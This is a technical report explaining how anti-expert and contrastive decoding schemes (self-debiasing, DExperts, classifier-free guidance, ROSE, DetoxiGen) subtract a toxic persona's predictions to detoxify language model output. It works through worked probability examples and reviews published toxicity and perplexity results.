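# How the quality of an anti-expert affects steering language models away from toxic personas

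## What is an anti-expert, and why subtract one?

Language models learn from web text, some of which is abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can produce insults or threats even after a harmless opening. Developers can train the model further on cleaner text, or they can leave the model unchanged and use an anti-expert to change how the software chooses each word. An anti-expert predicts how a toxic persona, a character that writes insulting, hateful or threatening text, would continue the text so far. The software computes these predictions alongside the model's own and lowers the probability of the words the persona favours. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the name for a model trained on toxic comments, but it also fits when a prompt supplies the persona.

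### How a model picks its next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a", and the vocabulary has three words: "teacher" with a logit of 3, "nice" with 2 and "pig" with 0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. The probability of "pig" falls to 0.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution, and rises to 12.2 per cent at a temperature of 2, which flattens it.

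Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, describe the two usual ways to choose a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In the example, greedy decoding never produces "pig", while sampling produces it about once in 28 tries. Real vocabularies contain many tokens that are each very unlikely but together not so rare, so most systems exclude them before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some total, often 0.9. The system then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so a small change at one position can change all the text that follows.

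The probabilities before any correction are the base distribution. Steering with an anti-expert needs another set to compare them with.

### Calling up the persona

An easy way to get a toxic persona is to prompt the model for one. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) adds a line before the text saying that what follows contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. A model trained to continue text plausibly then gives more probability to words that fit this description. In chat models, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and precedes the user's message, can have the same effect. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the key words in a common safety prompt with their opposites, producing a "helpless, threatful and harmful assistant" that answers any question. Such text is called a negative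 prompt. Users never see what the model would write under it, because the software needs only the probabilities.

Training gives a more thorough persona. Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on toxic web documents. The probability that at least one of 25 unprompted texts was toxic rose from 0.33 to 0.93. Liu and colleagues trained their anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and a matching "expert" on comments that no annotator had marked.

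A list of banned words is simpler than an anti-expert, but Schick and colleagues point out that a model can write something vile using only ordinary words, many of which are too useful to ban. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the opening is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and their toxic model then gives more weight to "her", which no blocklist would contain, than to "his". When Gehman and colleagues tried a blocklist on GPT-2, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25, after non-toxic openings, fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. A persona's predictions also amount to a list of what to avoid, but the software recomputes this list at every position and gives every token a weight. These predictions form the negative distribution, and the schemes differ in the formula they use to subtract it.

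### Why not simply forbid the behaviour?

Schick and colleagues proposed self-debiasing, which steers a model away from a toxic persona, instead of directly telling the model not to be toxic. A direct instruction needs a negation ("The following text does not contain a threat"), and language models of the time handled negation badly. Their more important reason was that such an instruction also implies a topic. People don't introduce a remark about the weather with "The following text is not racist", so a model that has learned how people write will give more probability to text related to racism and less to "the sun is shining". The instruction therefore shifts the probability of nearly every word. Self-debiasing leaves the relative odds of two words unchanged as long as the persona favours neither. It also allows separate negative prompts for threats, profanity and so on to run side by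 side.

This reasoning was untested, since Schick and colleagues compared their scheme with a word filter and further training on clean text, but not with a plain prohibition. The remark about negation described models from 2020 and 2021, so it needs to be checked on current ones.

Recent models still often overlook negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight of them questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", kept the ones each model got right, and asked them again with a negation inserted. Averaged over the test sets, the models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40. The more confident a model had been in its original answer, the more often it repeated it. Still, the ability to process negation does not seem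 to be entirely missing. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found components inside open-weight models that process negation correctly, along with attention modules in the late layers that override them with simple shortcuts. Disabling those modules greatly increased accuracy.

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, however, and answering it wrongly is different from ignoring a request to stay civil. An audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) is more relevant. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that open-source models in that audit endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under a simple negation. It also cites a 2023 finding that larger models were, if anything, less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions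 the model should follow) eased the problem.

The argument about topic has held up at least as well. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) opens with a failure familiar to users of instruction-tuned models, which often answer "Paris" when asked to name the capital of France without using that word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a forbidden word in nine open models and found that it rose right after the instruction "do not mention X". The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or no rise. Part of the effect may come from having just mentioned the word, since the baseline was the same word's probability after a long stretch of filler text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares forbidden, mentioned and omitted concepts by testing how easily each can be recovered from a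 model's internal states. Forbidden concepts were harder to recover than mentioned ones, but far easier than omitted ones. So a prohibition has some effect, but it still leaves the model much closer to the subject than leaving the subject out of the prompt would.

Prohibition can still help. Zhong and colleagues note that a tuned model generally gives safer answers with a safety prompt, though not reliably. Their method and that of Zhao and colleagues forbid harmful content in the ordinary prompt and also subtract a persona.

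### How hard to subtract, and what

Suppression, the measured fall in unwanted output, depends on both the subtraction coefficient and the quality of the negative distribution. The coefficient, written as alpha, gamma or lambda, sets how heavily the negative distribution counts. The neighbour example shows why a higher coefficient alone does not guarantee cleaner text.

A scheme might subtract half of the persona's logits from the base model's, a coefficient of 0.5. A competent toxic persona might give "teacher" a logit of 1, "nice" 0 and "pig" 4. If the negative prompt changes nothing, however, the persona's logits are identical to the base model's.

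| Next word | Base distribution | After subtracting the competent persona | After subtracting the failed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 70.5% | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| nice | 25.9% | 37.5% | 33.1% |
| pig | 3.5% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

Subtracting the competent persona cuts the insult's probability to a fifth of what it was. Subtracting the failed persona halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2, and makes the insult more than three times as likely. Raising the coefficient makes this worse. Some other formulas change nothing when the persona's distribution matches the model's, but no coefficient can make such a persona suppress the insult.

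Quality here means fidelity and specificity. Fidelity is how closely the negative distribution matches the way the unwanted behaviour would continue the text. Specificity is how nearly the distribution differs from its reference (the base model, or a matching non-toxic expert) in that behaviour alone. An anti-expert trained on angry web comments may also favour comment-section slang, so subtracting it will push the text away from slang as well. Liu and colleagues trained their non-toxic expert on comments from the same source partly for this reason.

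Zhao and colleagues varied the coefficient and the negative prompt separately. With the prompts fixed, raising the coefficient made answers safer up to a point, then less safe. The negative prompt also mattered. In a Llama-2 model without safety training, 68 per cent of answers to one set of harmful questions were harmless when the researchers subtracted the model's predictions with no system prompt, and 95 per cent were harmless when they subtracted its predictions under an optimised harmful persona. The rest of this report is about the harder question of how much depends on the persona and what makes one worth subtracting.

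### How researchers measure the effect

Much of the evidence rests on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings released by Gehman and colleagues. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, sampled equally from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, serves as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic. For each prompt in a "challenging" subset of 1,225, all five models tested without steering produced at least one highly toxic continuation. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and Schick and colleagues used the challenging ones, so their results are not directly comparable.

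The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a free service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive others out of the conversation. The API gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that the text is toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the API the field's de facto standard but deny that its score corresponds to any real-world quantity. This is one of several weaknesses in the measure. Jigsaw will also end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will then be able to score new methods on the same scale.

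Two statistics summarise the scores. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 sampled continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Plain GPT-2 has an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic ones. Both statistics depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they make the model look more toxic than its typical output is. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that about 2.6 per cent of single continuations were toxic, since $1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$. Schick and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt and counted how many reached 0.5, so their percentages are not comparable with the 25-sample figures.

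Steering can also damage the writing, and perplexity is the usual check. It measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but studies calculate it in different ways. Liu and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-2 XL, score the steered text, which measures the output's fluency. Schick and colleagues had the steered model predict Wikipedia articles, which tests whether steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

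Researchers usually test chat models on a set of harmful requests and measure the harmless rate, which is the share of responses that are harmless. Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to decide which responses were harmless, and Zhong and colleagues also used it to judge safety. A higher harmless rate is better, the opposite of a toxicity score. The two measures also detect different faults. Polite instructions for building a bomb would probably get a low toxicity score, but they count as harmful here, and a curt refusal counts as harmless.

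## How does each scheme compute the next word?

In all the main schemes, the software adds each chosen token to the anti-expert's input as well as the model's, so the anti-expert always continues the steered model's text instead of writing its own. The schemes differ in where the negative distribution comes from and in the formula that combines it with the base distribution.

To compare the arithmetic, suppose the text so far is "Everyone agreed that he was a" and only three words can follow.

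| Next word | Base distribution | Negative distribution |
|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| fool | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| neighbour | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Ordinary sampling would produce the insult three times in ten.

### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues get the negative distribution from the same model, with a description of the unwanted behaviour in front of the text. For each word $w$, the software subtracts the probability under the negative prompt, $p^-(w)$, from the base probability, $p(w)$:

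$$\Delta(w) = p(w) - p^-(w)$$

If the result is zero or more, the negative prompt has not made the word likelier, and the word keeps its weight. If the result is negative, the software scales the word down:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto \begin{cases} p(w) & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}\, p(w) & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the software divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The subtraction coefficient is $\lambda$, and Schick and colleagues tried values of 10, 50 and 100. They reduced the weights of penalised words rather than setting them to zero, because a single zero-weight word in a test article would have made the perplexity infinite. The exponential was sometimes so small that the computer rounded it to zero, so they added a floor of 0.01, which means that no word loses more than 99 per cent of its weight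 before the final division.

In the example, "kind" and "neighbour" are both less likely under the negative prompt, so they keep their weights. For "fool", the difference is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. With $\lambda = 10$, the multiplier would be $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, which the floor raises to 0.01. The weight of "fool" falls to 0.003. Dividing each weight by the new total, 0.703, gives 0.71 for "kind", 0.004 for "fool" and 0.28 for "neighbour".

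Because the penalty depends on the absolute difference between the two probabilities, it is small for rare words. Suppose a slur has a base probability of 0.001 and a probability of 0.01 under the negative prompt. The persona makes it ten times more likely, but the difference is only 0.009. At $\lambda = 10$ the slur loses about 9 per cent of its weight, and even at $\lambda = 100$ it loses only about 60 per cent. Schemes that use ratios penalise such a word far more.

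To avoid several behaviours at once, the software computes a difference for each description and uses the lowest, so it penalises a word if any one description makes that word likelier. Schick and colleagues used six descriptions together in their main test. They also point out a weakness, which the other schemes share. The software scores each word using only the text before it, so it may penalise a word that turns out to be harmless once the sentence is complete.

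### DExperts

Liu and colleagues work with logits, and they use two extra models. If $z$ stands for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the non-toxic expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's, the new distribution is

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big), \quad\text{or}\quad \tilde p(w) \propto p(w)\left(\frac{p^+(w)}{p^-(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the second form, the software multiplies each word's base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$. If the expert and anti-expert give a word the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the word keeps its weight, however common or rare it is in the comments they were trained on. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 for toxicity.

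They also tested a version with only the anti-expert, in which the base model takes the expert's place:

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^-\big), \quad\text{or}\quad \tilde p(w) \propto \frac{p(w)^{1+\alpha}}{p^-(w)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the software squares each word's base probability and divides the result by its probability under the negative persona. This gives weights of 2.5 for "kind", 0.1125 for "fool" and 0.4 for "neighbour", which normalise to probabilities of 0.83, 0.04 and 0.13. The insult almost disappears, but "neighbour" also falls, from 0.20 to 0.13. Although both remaining words are harmless, the formula favours "kind" because the persona cuts its probability to a fifth of the base value and that of "neighbour" only to a half.

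The anti-expert can be a different model from the one it steers, as long as both use the same tokens. Liu and colleagues used specialists built from GPT-2 to steer GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so the next token had to be one of those.

### Classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt

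Classifier-free guidance began as a way to make image generators follow their prompts more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. The software runs one model under two prompts, the wanted prompt $c$ and the negative prompt $\bar c$, and combines the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities:

$$\log \tilde p(w) = \log p(w \mid \bar c) + \gamma\,\big(\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w \mid \bar c)\big) + \text{constant}$$

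The calculation starts at the negative prompt's distribution and moves towards the wanted prompt's as $\gamma$ increases. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the persona's distribution, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary decoding. Steering begins above 1, where the result moves past the ordinary distribution and further from the persona.

Collecting the terms gives $\gamma \log p(w \mid c) - (\gamma - 1)\log p(w \mid \bar c)$, which is the anti-expert-only form of DExperts with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$. One formula uses logits and the other log-probabilities, but the result is the same because a log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax cancels such constants. With the example's numbers, guidance at $\gamma = 2$ again gives 0.83, 0.04 and 0.13.

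The schemes differ in the source of the negative distribution, which here needs no training. In their chatbot test, Sanchez and colleagues used the chatbot's standard system prompt as the negative prompt. The wanted prompt was the same text with a change, such as a request for a sad response. They did not use a toxic persona, but a developer who wanted to steer away from one would use its description as $\bar c$.

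### ROSE

ROSE, the scheme of Zhong and colleagues, also runs one model under two prompts, an ordinary safety prompt and a "reverse" prompt that asks for the opposite. The formula is

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z - \alpha\, z^-\big), \quad\text{or}\quad \tilde p(w) \propto \frac{p(w)}{p^-(w)^{\alpha}}$$

where $z$ comes from the safety prompt and $z^-$ from the reverse prompt. Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for free text and 0.7 for classification tasks. At 0.5 the software divides each base probability by the square root of the negative one. The weights in the example are 1.58, 0.34 and 0.63, and the probabilities are 0.62 for "kind", 0.13 for "fool" and 0.25 for "neighbour".

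ROSE's published algorithm uses greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, so here it would write "kind" with or without steering. Subtraction changes the output only when it changes which token ranks first. If ROSE sampled instead, the steering would look weak, since 13 per cent is still a high rate of insults.

### DetoxiGen

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DetoxiGen, which combines a trained persona with the convenience of a prompt. It places 100 "virtual tokens" in front of the text. These are vectors of numbers that take the place of words but need not correspond to real ones. Training adjusts these vectors, without changing the model's own weights, until the model predicts toxic comments well. The comments come from the same Jigsaw collection that Liu and colleagues used.

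DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities directly:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto \mathrm{clip}\big(p(w) + \alpha\,(p(w) - p^-(w)),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Subtraction can produce invalid probabilities, so the clip function raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. The software then divides each value by the total. Niu and colleagues subtracted probabilities rather than logits because this worked better in their first experiments. With $\alpha = 1$, the example gives 0.9 for "kind", −0.2 for "fool" and 0.3 for "neighbour". After clipping and division, these become 0.75, 0 and 0.25.

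Clipping sets a word's probability to zero once the persona's probability for it reaches $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ times the base probability. This threshold is twice the base probability at $\alpha = 1$, but only 1.2 times at $\alpha = 5$, the value that Niu and colleagues use. At $\alpha = 5$, even a harmless word is therefore ruled out if the persona makes it 25% more likely.

Because of the upper limit, raising the coefficient to $\alpha = 5$ brings the two harmless words closer together. The formula gives "kind" a score of 2.5, which clipping cuts to 1, while "neighbour" keeps its score of 0.7. The final probabilities are 0.59 for "kind", 0.41 for "neighbour" and 0 for the third word. In anti-expert-only DExperts, by contrast, a higher coefficient would drive the two harmless words further apart.

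### Which formulas are the same?

| Scheme and coefficient | kind | fool | neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.71 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Anti-expert-only DExperts, α = 1 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Guidance, γ = 2 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ROSE, α = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| DetoxiGen, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The table does not rank the schemes, because a coefficient of 1 means something different in each formula. Some of the differences are only notational. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, show that DExperts and guidance are both weighted sums of log-probabilities. They also show that the distribution given by such a sum minimises a weighted total of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The base model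 has a positive weight and the anti-expert a negative one, so the formula finds the distribution that best combines staying close to the base model with moving away from the persona.

ROSE belongs to this family too, with one complication. For any $\alpha$ below 1,

$$z - \alpha z^- = (1-\alpha)\big[(1+\beta)\,z - \beta z^-\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The bracket is anti-expert-only DExperts with coefficient $\beta$, and the factor in front of it acts as a temperature of $1/(1-\alpha)$. ROSE with $\alpha = 0.5$ is therefore anti-expert-only DExperts with $\beta = 1$ and a temperature of 2, while $\alpha = 0.7$ corresponds to $\beta$ of about 2.3 and a temperature of about 3.3. Dekoninck and colleagues' general formula divides by the sum of the weights. That sum is always 1 in DExperts and guidance but $1 - \alpha$ in ROSE, so dividing by it would remove the extra temperature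 and make the schemes identical.

The temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, because it never changes the order of the tokens. Given the same persona and no other restrictions, ROSE at 0.5 and guidance at 2 would therefore produce exactly the same text under greedy decoding. The temperature matters a good deal under sampling, where it accounts for the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.13 for "fool". It also makes ROSE the only one of these formulas that changes the distribution when the persona's predictions are identical to the model's. In that case, a ROSE coefficient of 1 would cancel the logits and make every token equally likely, and a coefficient above 1 would reverse the order, making the least likely tokens the most likely.

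Changing a coefficient cannot turn self-debiasing or DetoxiGen into the other schemes, because both use absolute differences between probabilities instead of ratios. Self-debiasing also never favors a word for being unlike the persona.

The one-sided rule matters most for words unrelated to toxicity. In the base distribution, "kind" is 2.5 times as likely as "neighbour", and steering would ideally preserve that ratio. Subtraction preserves the odds between two words only if the gap between base and negative logits is the same for both. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out this condition for models that describe images, where the same formula as in anti-expert-only DExperts is used to keep the models from mentioning objects that aren't there. The next table gives the odds of "kind" against "neighbour" for three personas, with "fool" taking the rest of each persona's probability.

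| Scheme and coefficient | Persona: kind 0.10, neighbour 0.10 | Persona: kind 0.10, neighbour 0.04 | Persona: kind 0.05, neighbour 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Anti-expert-only DExperts, α = 1 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 18.8 |
| ROSE, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| DetoxiGen, α = 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Only self-debiasing keeps the odds at 2.5 for all three. ROSE keeps them there when the persona gives both words the same probability. Anti-expert-only DExperts does so when the persona shares the model's preference between the two words, as does DetoxiGen if clipping doesn't interfere. A persona that differed from the model only in its insults would share that preference. These schemes therefore depend on the persona's specificity in a way that self-debiasing does not.

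The full version of DExperts has another way to protect harmless words. Suppose online commenters, rude or polite, would use "neighbour" three times as often as "kind" here. The anti-expert then gives 0.05 to "kind" and 0.15 to "neighbour", as in the last column, and the non-toxic expert might give 0.20 to "kind", 0.20 to "fool" and 0.60 to "neighbour". The expert's probability is four times the anti-expert's for both harmless words, so the commenters' preference for "neighbour" cancels out. With $\alpha = 1$, the final probabilities are 0.70 for "kind", 0.03 for "fool" and 0.28 for "neighbour", and the odds of "kind" over "neighbour" return to 2.5.

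Self-debiasing has limits too. Schick and colleagues concede that it often penalises words that contribute nothing to the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the persona gave the harmless word "neighbour" a probability of 0.25, slightly more than the base model does, the word would lose about 40 per cent of its weight.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) later applied the one-sided rule to logits, using a small model trained on toxic text to help rewrite toxic passages. The method lowers the logits of only those tokens that the toxic model prefers by the largest margins. It sets the strength from the distance between the two distributions, so nobody has to choose a coefficient. This design addresses a problem with ordinary contrastive decoding, which suppressed too many informative tokens and produced incoherent text.

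### The plausibility filter

Dividing by a very small probability gives a very large number, which is a problem for any scheme that works with ratios. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which subtracts a small model from a large one to get less repetitive prose, includes an example. The large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gave it eight in a hundred trillion. Both probabilities were tiny, but the first was more than 30,000 times the second, so "NetMessage" got the highest score of any token.

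Their score was a plain ratio. Anti-expert-only DExperts is safer because it puts more weight on the base model than on the anti-expert, but the margin shrinks as the coefficient rises. If "NetMessage", with those two probabilities, were added to the three words in the example, its probability would be less than 0.01 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 24 per cent at $\alpha = 2$.

A plausibility filter prevents this by taking the candidates from the base model's distribution before any subtraction. Li and colleagues keep only tokens whose probability is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. Liu and colleagues apply ordinary top-k or nucleus sampling to the base distribution before combining the logits. A filter applied after subtraction would let "NetMessage" through. DetoxiGen also takes its candidates from the base model's nucleus. In the three-word example, none of these filters removes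 anything. Li and colleagues' threshold would be 0.05, which all three words exceed, and a nucleus of 0.9 includes "neighbour" because "kind" and "fool" together reach only 0.80.

Guidance, as Sanchez and colleagues define it, has no filter. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added the one-tenth rule to it in a study of how well chatbots obey their system prompts, and found modest gains. ROSE has no filter either. At 0.5 it would give "NetMessage" a very low score, but at 0.7 it would choose "NetMessage" ahead of "kind". Such extreme disagreement is probably much rarer between two prompts for one model than between two models whose sizes differ a hundredfold. Self-debiasing doesn't need a filter, because it only lowers words' probabilities. When the software divides by the total, the probabilities of the other words all rise by the same factor, and a word with a probability of three in a billion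 stays about that unlikely.

The filter also limits what subtraction can do. Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.92, which can happen after a hostile enough opening. No other token then reaches a tenth of that, and the insult alone fills a nucleus of 0.9, so it is the only candidate left and no coefficient can remove it. Without a filter, anti-expert-only DExperts at $\alpha = 1$ would cut its probability to about 0.57 if the persona gave it 0.99. Li and colleagues saw this limit as an advantage because it keeps obvious continuations, such as the second half of the word "unicorn", from being subtracted away. In detoxification, however, the filter also protects the insults to which the base model gives the highest probabilities.

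A filter can also improve results by itself, which makes schemes harder to compare. Chen and colleagues tested four schemes for image descriptions with and without a filter. The filter reduced the number of invented objects under all four, even though the negative distributions stayed the same. This is less of a problem for the main toxicity results for DExperts and DetoxiGen. In both studies the unsteered model also used nucleus sampling at 0.9, so the filter alone cannot explain the difference between the steered and unsteered models.

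### What each scheme costs

| Scheme | Source of the negative distribution | Model runs per token | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | Same model, one prompt per behaviour | 1 plus the number of behaviours | No |
| DExperts | Model trained on toxic comments, with a matching expert | 3 | Yes |
| Anti-expert-only DExperts | Model trained on toxic comments | 2 | Yes |
| Guidance | Same model, negative prompt | 2 | No |
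| ROSE | Same model, reverse prompt | 2 | No |
| DetoxiGen | Same model, 100 trained virtual tokens | 2 | Yes |

Self-debiasing uses six descriptions, so it needs seven runs for every token, the most computation of any scheme in the table. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes a problem when there are many behaviours to avoid.

The number of runs is only a rough guide to the time, because the models can differ in size. Liu and colleagues measured how long it took to write 20 tokens on a single graphics card. GPT-2 Large alone took 0.094 seconds. Adding a large anti-expert raised this to 0.248 seconds, and adding a large expert as well raised it to 0.334. With an expert and anti-expert both built from the smallest GPT-2, it took 0.186 seconds, less than with the large anti-expert alone. An older method, which adjusts the model's internal states with the help of a toxicity classifier,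 took over 25 seconds.

DExperts also has to train its specialists and keep them in memory. Training the large anti-expert took 1 hour 37 minutes, while the large expert took more than 14 hours because there are far more non-toxic comments to train on. DetoxiGen stores almost nothing extra because each virtual token in GPT-2 Large consists of 1,280 numbers, so the whole persona takes up 128,000 numbers, compared with 774 million in the model. The schemes that rely on ordinary prompts require no training.

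Two runs of one model take about as much computation as one run of a model twice the size, so a developer could run the bigger model instead. Sanchez and colleagues compared these options on nine general benchmarks, using guidance without a toxic persona. The two did not differ significantly on five, and each did better on two of the other four. The guided model needs less memory, which is an advantage when memory is scarce. But these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and a bigger model is not necessarily less toxic.

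Some of the extra computation can be avoided. Dekoninck and colleagues adapted speculative sampling, in which a fast calculation proposes several tokens and a slower one checks them all in a single run. Their version postpones the slower parts of the formula and evaluates them for several tokens together. A rule for rejecting and redrawing tokens keeps the final distribution exactly the same as the full formula's. This reduced the number of model runs by up to 64 per cent.

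Another approach is to subtract only some of the time. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), which is about reasoning, not toxicity, uses the second run only where the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This would suit detoxification less well, because a model can be very confident when it produces an insult. *CARE* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes normally until a check finds unsafe content in the last few tokens. The software then discards those tokens and rewrites them with subtraction, using an uncensored copy of the same chat model as the anti-expert. Harmless conversations avoid the extra computation, but unsafe content that the check misses is not corrected.

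All of these schemes need the model's logits or probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model may not fully reveal. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) avoids this requirement by adjusting the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its input, and observing how the output changes. It doesn't alter how the model chooses tokens.

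## What does turning up the subtraction achieve, and what does it cost?

Every scheme lets the developer choose how strongly to subtract the anti-expert. Several studies kept the anti-expert fixed and varied only the subtraction coefficient, so their results show the effect of strength alone. Small coefficients usually bring most of the benefit. Increasing the coefficient further adds less benefit and more drawbacks, and in some studies it makes the output worse.

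### Self-debiasing at three strengths

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the 1,225 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model continued each prompt by 20 tokens using beam search, which kept the three most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. The negative prompts described six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexual explicitness, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The percentages below are the shares of continuations that Perspective API flagged.

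| Method | Toxicity | Threats | Average of all six | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no steering | 61.1% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 11.3% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | 15.4% | 27.2% | not reported |
| Word filter and λ = 10 | 36.5% | 11.7% | 22.2% | not reported |
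| Further pretraining | 51.5% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Further pretraining and λ = 10 | 40.8% | 10.1% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

Setting λ to 10 lowers the average by 10.6 points and raises perplexity by only 0.1. Going from 10 to 50 lowers the average by another 8 points and raises perplexity by 1.6, and going from 50 to 100 lowers the average by 3.2 points and raises perplexity by 2.2.

The formula makes this pattern likely. A word's weight falls to the floor of 0.01 when its probability under the persona exceeds its base probability by 0.46 at λ = 10, or by only 0.046 at λ = 100. Raising λ therefore mainly increases the penalty on words with smaller gaps, because the words with the largest gaps are already at or near the floor. A word with a gap of 0.02 keeps 82 per cent of its weight at λ = 10, 37 per cent at 50 and 14 per cent at 100. Some of these words are rare slurs, but others are harmless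 and were made slightly more likely by the negative prompt. Schick and colleagues attribute the rise in perplexity to these harmless words.

The first baseline, a word filter that blocked 403 banned words, did slightly better on average than self-debiasing at λ = 10. It hardly reduced threats, though, presumably because a threat needn't contain any banned words. Its overall score may also overstate its effect, since Perspective API relies on individual words to score a text. For the second baseline, Schick and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 XL on 10,000 web documents that scored below 0.25 on every attribute. This reduced the attributes less than even the weakest self-debiasing did, and it raised perplexity more.

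Adding self-debiasing at λ = 10 cut the average by 27 per cent in the plain model, by 24 per cent after further pretraining and by 19 per cent on top of the word filter. The smaller reduction with the filter suggests that the two methods remove some of the same words.

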